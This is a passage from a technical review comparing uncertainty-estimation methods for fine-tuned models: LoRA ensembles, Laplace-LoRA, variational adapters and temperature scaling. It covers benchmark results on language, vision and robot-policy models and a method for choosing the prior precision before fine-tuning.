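Neither method carries over directly to a large language model. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large general dataset, takes so much computation that nobody repeats it five times to get an ensemble. A full Laplace approximation is even less feasible, because the covariance matrix for 7 billion weights would fill about 200 million terabytes. Most people who use such a model only fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, so researchers apply both methods to the small set of weights that fine-tuning changes.

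### An ensemble or a Gaussian over a small adapter

The usual way to fine-tune a large model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps a layer's pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, which together form the adapter:

W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with d inputs and n outputs, A has r rows and d columns, and B has n rows and r columns. The rank r is small, often 8. If d and n are both 3,584 and r is 8, W₀ has 12.8 million weights and the adapter has 57,344.

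A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters on the same data with different random seeds, runs the model once with each and averages the probabilities. Ten adapters add less than 5% to the size of this layer. But training the ensemble takes ten fine-tuning runs, and each prediction takes ten passes through the entire model.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues proposed the Laplace counterpart, Laplace-LoRA, in 2024. It starts from one trained adapter:

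1. Place a Gaussian prior with precision λ on the adapter's weights.
2. Compute the curvature of the loss over those weights, in KFAC form, from the fine-tuning data.
3. For each test input, backpropagate through the model to find how each possible answer's logit depends on the adapter's weights.
4. Use the linearised model to turn the Gaussian over the weights into a Gaussian over the logits, then average the softmax over samples from it.

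The curvature takes far more memory than the adapter. In the example layer, KFAC needs a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix for the inputs of A and another for the outputs of B. Together they have 25.7 million entries, twice as many as the frozen layer and 448 times as many as the adapter. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, explain that Yang and colleagues therefore had to compress these matrices to low rank. They also point out that backpropagation at test time makes the method hard to use when computing resources are limited.

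### What a shared base model hides

All the adapters in a LoRA ensemble sit on the same W₀. Their disagreement therefore shows only part of the uncertainty about a prediction p:

Var(p) = E[Var(p | W₀)] + Var(E[p | W₀])

The first term is the spread among adapters on one base model. The second is the spread between base models that someone might have pretrained instead, which an ensemble on a single base cannot measure. Suppose adapters on one base model give an answer a probability of 0.9 on average, those on another give it 0.5, and the standard deviation among adapters is 0.02 in both cases. The total variance is 0.0004 + 0.04, so an ensemble on either base captures about 1% of it. A Laplace approximation over one adapter also misses the second term.

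LoRA's initialization adds to the problem. B starts at zero, so every member initially makes the same predictions as the pretrained model. Members can disagree only where fine-tuning changes those predictions in a way that depends on the random seed. If fine-tuning doesn't change the prediction on a question, every member gives the base model's answer with the base model's confidence.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report a test that fits this account. They fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights on elementary science questions and tested it on harder physics questions with four options. The base model did not know this subject, and both methods were far too confident about it. An ensemble of ten adapters got 27.5% right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Its NLL was 1.79, worse than the 1.39 (ln 4) from giving each option a probability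 of 25%. Its ECE was 35%, which implies an average confidence of around 60%. The Laplace approximation did only slightly better, with an NLL of 1.69.

### Ten adapters against one Gaussian

Bayesian Adaptation Gym is a benchmark of uncertainty methods for adapters. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues used it to compare nine methods on Qwen3 language models (0.6 to 14 billion weights) and Qwen3-VL models (2 to 8 billion), which also accept images. Every adapter had rank 8 and trained for 5,000 steps on batches of four examples. Each ensemble had ten adapters, and the results are averages over four seeds.

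The comparison depends heavily on model size. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Model size | NLL, one adapter | NLL, ensemble | NLL, Laplace | NLL, one adapter with temperature | ECE, ensemble | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.964 | 2.526 | 1.034 | 1.060 | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.973 | 1.423 | 0.737 | 0.658 | 14.7% | 18.3% |
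| 4 billion | 1.002 | 0.738 | 0.717 | 0.373 | 7.6% | 31.9% |
| 8 billion | 0.833 | 0.640 | 0.853 | 0.277 | 6.5% | 42.9% |
| 14 billion | 0.544 | 0.328 | 0.851 | 0.219 | 4.9% | 45.7% |

The Laplace approximation was far better than the ensemble on the smallest model and far worse on the largest. At 14 billion weights, it answered 90% of the questions correctly but had an ECE of 46%. Only 10% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most ten points of the ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which means the Gaussian was much too wide.

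ARC-Challenge is an unfavourable case for Laplace, though. The Laplace approximation had a lower NLL than the ensemble in nine of the eleven comparisons on ordinary test data with the two 8-billion-parameter models (seven with text and four with images). The exceptions were ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. For image classifiers trained from scratch, the ensemble usually has the lower NLL.

Temperature scaling of one adapter beat the Laplace approximation in eight of the eleven comparisons and the ensemble in ten. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature. Temperature scaling did well partly because fine-tuning improves accuracy very little on many standard test sets. On ARC-Challenge, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the uncertainty methods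 were mostly correcting the model's confidence. The benchmark therefore adds tasks that the pretrained models do badly. On one of these, matching a plotted curve to its formula, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67% to 97%.

### Does more data close the gap?

Winogrande, a set of sentences in which the model must choose what fills a blank, comes with training sets of several sizes. These are the NLLs for the 8-billion model:

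| Training questions | One adapter | Ensemble | Laplace | One adapter with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.030 | 2.540 | 0.652 | 0.636 |
| 640 | 2.614 | 1.803 | 0.605 | 0.583 |
| 2,558 | 1.415 | 0.738 | 0.466 | 0.516 |
| 10,234 | 0.362 | 0.358 | 0.338 | 0.369 |

Assigning equal probability to two options gives a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693. The ensemble's loss was higher than that until it had over 10,000 training questions, even though it answered 71% to 82% of the test questions correctly. Averaging the predictions of ten overconfident adapters still gave an overconfident prediction.

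Samplawski and colleagues take the convergence in the last row as a sign that Bayesian methods are most useful when training data are scarce. The fixed length of training could also explain it. Each adapter is trained for 5,000 steps of four examples, or 20,000 examples in total, which is 125 passes through the smallest training set and two through the largest. Much of the overconfidence on small sets could come from training for too long, and stopping earlier might have removed it without any uncertainty method.

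Temperature scaling also had an advantage in this test. Winogrande has no official validation set, so Samplawski and colleagues made one from 30,164 spare training questions. Someone with only 160 labelled questions for training would not have 30,164 more for fitting a single temperature, and if they did, they would train on most of them.

### Two weak baselines

The benchmark put the ensemble at a disadvantage because Samplawski and colleagues fitted a temperature to the single adapter but not to the ensemble's averaged prediction. With its own temperature, the ensemble would probably match the scaled single adapter on most tasks and beat it where averaging raises accuracy. On diagrams from mathematics problems, for example, the ensemble of 8-billion-parameter models got 57.1% right, compared with 51.3% for the single adapter.

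The ensemble members also seem to have been worse than ordinary adapters. On the curve-matching task, the 8-billion-parameter ensemble had an NLL of 0.132, while a single adapter had 0.092. An ensemble's NLL cannot exceed the average NLL of its members, so these members must have averaged at least 0.132. The ensemble was also less accurate, at 95.2% against 96.6%, and the same pattern held for the smaller models. Samplawski and colleagues trained the ten adapters in parallel, and that procedure may have differed in some way from ordinary training.

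The Laplace approximation's problem is easier to identify. On ARC-Challenge with the 14-billion-weight model, a large enough λ would have lowered its NLL from 0.851 to the single adapter's 0.544, and an intermediate value might have done better. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and Yang and colleagues had developed the Laplace method on Llama-2-7B, an older model.

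The steady rise in ECE with model size also suggests that the Gaussian was too wide for the larger models. In directions that the data do not constrain, the variance of a logit is the sum of its squared derivatives with respect to the adapter weights, divided by λ, and larger models have more of these weights. Larger models also answer the training questions more confidently, which reduces the curvature that narrows the Gaussian. Both effects would produce this trend if nobody adjusted λ for model size, but they do not prove that λ was the cause.

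### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

The methods that did best in Bayesian Adaptation Gym are variational. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop), by Wang and colleagues (2024), learns a mean and a spread for every entry of A:

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ∘ ε)

Here ε is random noise, drawn afresh for each sample. BLoB adds about 40% to the number of trained parameters. ScalaBL, which Samplawski and colleagues' 2025 paper introduced, puts a short random vector s, with only r entries, between the two matrices:

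W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

This takes about 1,000 extra parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with millions for BLoB, and has been applied to a model with 32 billion parameters.

In the eleven comparisons at 8 billion weights, BLoB had a lower NLL than the ensemble every time and ScalaBL nine times. On ARC-Challenge, their NLLs were 0.258 and 0.264, against 0.640 for the ensemble. The scaled single adapter reached 0.277, so part of their lead over the ensemble again comes from better-calibrated confidence. Each method needs one training run instead of ten, although each prediction still takes ten passes. These results are a good reason to include a variational method among the baselines for adapters.

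### Noisy images, memory and choosing what to label

Samplawski and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter image model on yes-or-no questions about medical scans, adding increasing amounts of random noise to the scans. Every method became less accurate. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters still had low entropy on the questions they got wrong, while the Laplace approximation and the variational methods had much higher entropy on theirs. Temperature scaling was competitive here too.

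The Laplace approximation needed much more memory for prediction than any other method, and the gap widened with model size. The ensemble used no more memory than a single adapter because it ran its members one after another, but it was much slower. Laplace predictions were slower than those from an ordinary adapter, though they don't need a separate forward pass for each sample.

The benchmark also tests active learning, in which the model's predictions determine which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten labelled examples from the curve-matching task. In each round, they trained an adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples by mutual information and added the ten highest to the training set. The ensemble and the variational methods reached a lower NLL than ordinary adapters, and ScalaBL did best. The Laplace approximation was the only Bayesian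 method that did not help. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that such small training sets gave a poor estimate of the curvature. A badly chosen λ would also hurt most with so few data, because the prior then determines most of the Gaussian.

The test used entropy instead of mutual information to choose examples for ordinary adapters, so it cannot separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of a better selection method.

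### Two robot policies against a diagonal Gaussian

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compared the two approaches on SmolVLA, a model with 550 million weights that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. It generates a movement by starting from random noise x₀ and following a learned velocity field v in small steps, from s = 0 to s = 1. To measure epistemic uncertainty, Römer and colleagues follow the path of one network and add up how far a second network's velocity differs along the way:

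u = average over steps of s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁(x_s) − v₂(x_s)‖²

The second network was either the same pretrained model fine-tuned again with the data in a different order, or a random draw from a last-layer Laplace approximation. A good score should be high on tasks where the robot often fails. Over the first five rounds of a fine-tuning experiment, the two-member ensemble's scores tracked success rates on ten simulated household tasks much more closely than the Laplace scores did. Larger ensembles did little better than two members in this test.

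Fitting the Laplace approximation also took longer, at about five hours per checkpoint on one graphics processor, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune the second ensemble member.

This is good evidence for a two-member ensemble, but weak evidence against Laplace approximations in general. The approximation was diagonal, so it ignored all correlations between weights. Suppose a last layer has two features that were both 1 in all 99 training examples, with unit noise variance and λ = 1. The table shows the variance that each form of covariance gives the output:

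| Features | Full covariance | Diagonal covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, as in training | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 and −1, a new combination | 2.00 | 0.02 |

The full covariance gives higher uncertainty for the new combination, while the diagonal one gives both inputs the same uncertainty. With the squared-error loss used here, the full covariance of a last layer would have taken little computation. Every output has the same block of curvature, the sum of the feature products φφᵀ divided by the noise variance, and different outputs do not interact, so one matrix with a row and a column for each feature is enough. The features come from an ordinary forward pass.

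The five hours therefore probably come from how the software computed the curvature and how much data it processed, not from the method itself. Römer and colleagues used every frame of the training episodes for the fit, whereas fine-tuning the second ensemble member used 128,000 frames (4,000 steps of 32). The comparison also used a single sample from the Gaussian, although the variance of a last layer's output has an exact formula.

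Another experiment by Römer and colleagues suggests that covering only the last layer was a more serious limitation. The task was to detect real robot failures, and the score was balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing. A two-member ensemble scored 70% in its fastest configuration. When they replaced the second member with a copy of the first and added random noise to nearly all the copy's weights, the score was 68%, with no extra training. When they added noise only to the part that generates movements, leaving the image and language part unchanged, the score was at most 62%. They tried many noise levels and reported the best, so the scores with noise may be a little optimistic. The results still suggest that much of the useful uncertainty lies in the earlier layers, which a last-layer Gaussian leaves out. An approximation over the whole model would include those layers, but Römer and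 colleagues thought it would take too much computation.

### Choosing the prior before fine-tuning

The best case for applying Laplace approximations to adapters comes from work on λ. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) estimates λ from the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning.

If every entry of A and B has a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, each entry of their product has variance r/λ². LoRA normally multiplies the product by a constant α/r, so the variance of a weight change becomes

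θ = α²/(rλ²)

One weight change has to account for all the labels at once. If the pretrained model errs in the same direction on two examples, and the same change to the weights would correct both errors, that is evidence that a large change is plausible. Write r_n for the error on example n (the label minus the predicted probability) and g_n for the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. To first order, the expected product of two errors is

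E[r_n r_m] ≈ θ g_n·g_m

Fitting θ to all pairs of examples by least squares gives

θ = Σ_{n≠m} r_n r_m (g_n·g_m) / Σ_{n≠m} (g_n·g_m)²

and then λ = α/√(θr). For example, with α = 16, r = 8 and θ = 10⁻⁶, λ is about 5,700. Leaving out the pairs with n = m removes the noise in individual labels, which would otherwise inflate the estimate. The calculation takes one forward and backward pass over the data, and no more than 40 seconds in the experiments, against 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

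Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the estimate on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model much smaller than those in Bayesian Adaptation Gym. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, product reviews and news articles, with 64 to 4,096 training examples. All the methods used the same adapter and KFAC curvature and differed only in λ. The new estimate gave a lower NLL than the adapter alone in all 46 runs. It also beat tuning λ by marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples.

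Choosing λ by trying many values on held-out data was better still, by 0.03 to 0.09. Adding a temperature to the new method's predictions reduced that gap to 0.01 or less when there were at least 256 examples. With 64 examples, the held-out set had only 13, and fitting a temperature made the predictions worse. An estimate that needs no held-out data is most useful when data is this scarce.

For the three review tasks, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used mutual information to separate reviews from news articles. The new estimate gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 and beat the value chosen on held-out data in 30 of 34 runs, even though the held-out value gave better probabilities on ordinary inputs. When the model was trained to classify news and the unfamiliar inputs were film reviews, the held-out value gave an AUROC 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

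The estimate worked less well for larger adapters. The formula makes λ proportional to 1/√r, so λ falls by a factor of 4 between ranks 4 and 64. The best value on held-out data fell by a factor of nearly 16, almost in proportion to 1/r. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to the linearised prediction, whose variance depends on rank differently from the prior's. A fitted temperature removed the resulting loss.

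### Was it the method or the tuning?

In the experiments on RoBERTa-large, changing only λ can make a Laplace approximation clearly better or worse than the adapter it starts from. Given this and the results on ARC-Challenge, poor tuning is the most likely explanation for at least some of the bad results in Bayesian Adaptation Gym. The collapse on satellite images and cell treatments in the tests by Seligmann and colleagues looks similar.

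Better tuning would not reduce the memory the curvature requires. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also did not compare their method with an adapter ensemble, so nobody knows whether a well-tuned Laplace approximation would keep its lead over an ensemble that had its own temperature. Repeating the ARC-Challenge test at all five model sizes, with λ chosen separately for each size and ordinary adapters as the ensemble members, would answer much of this.
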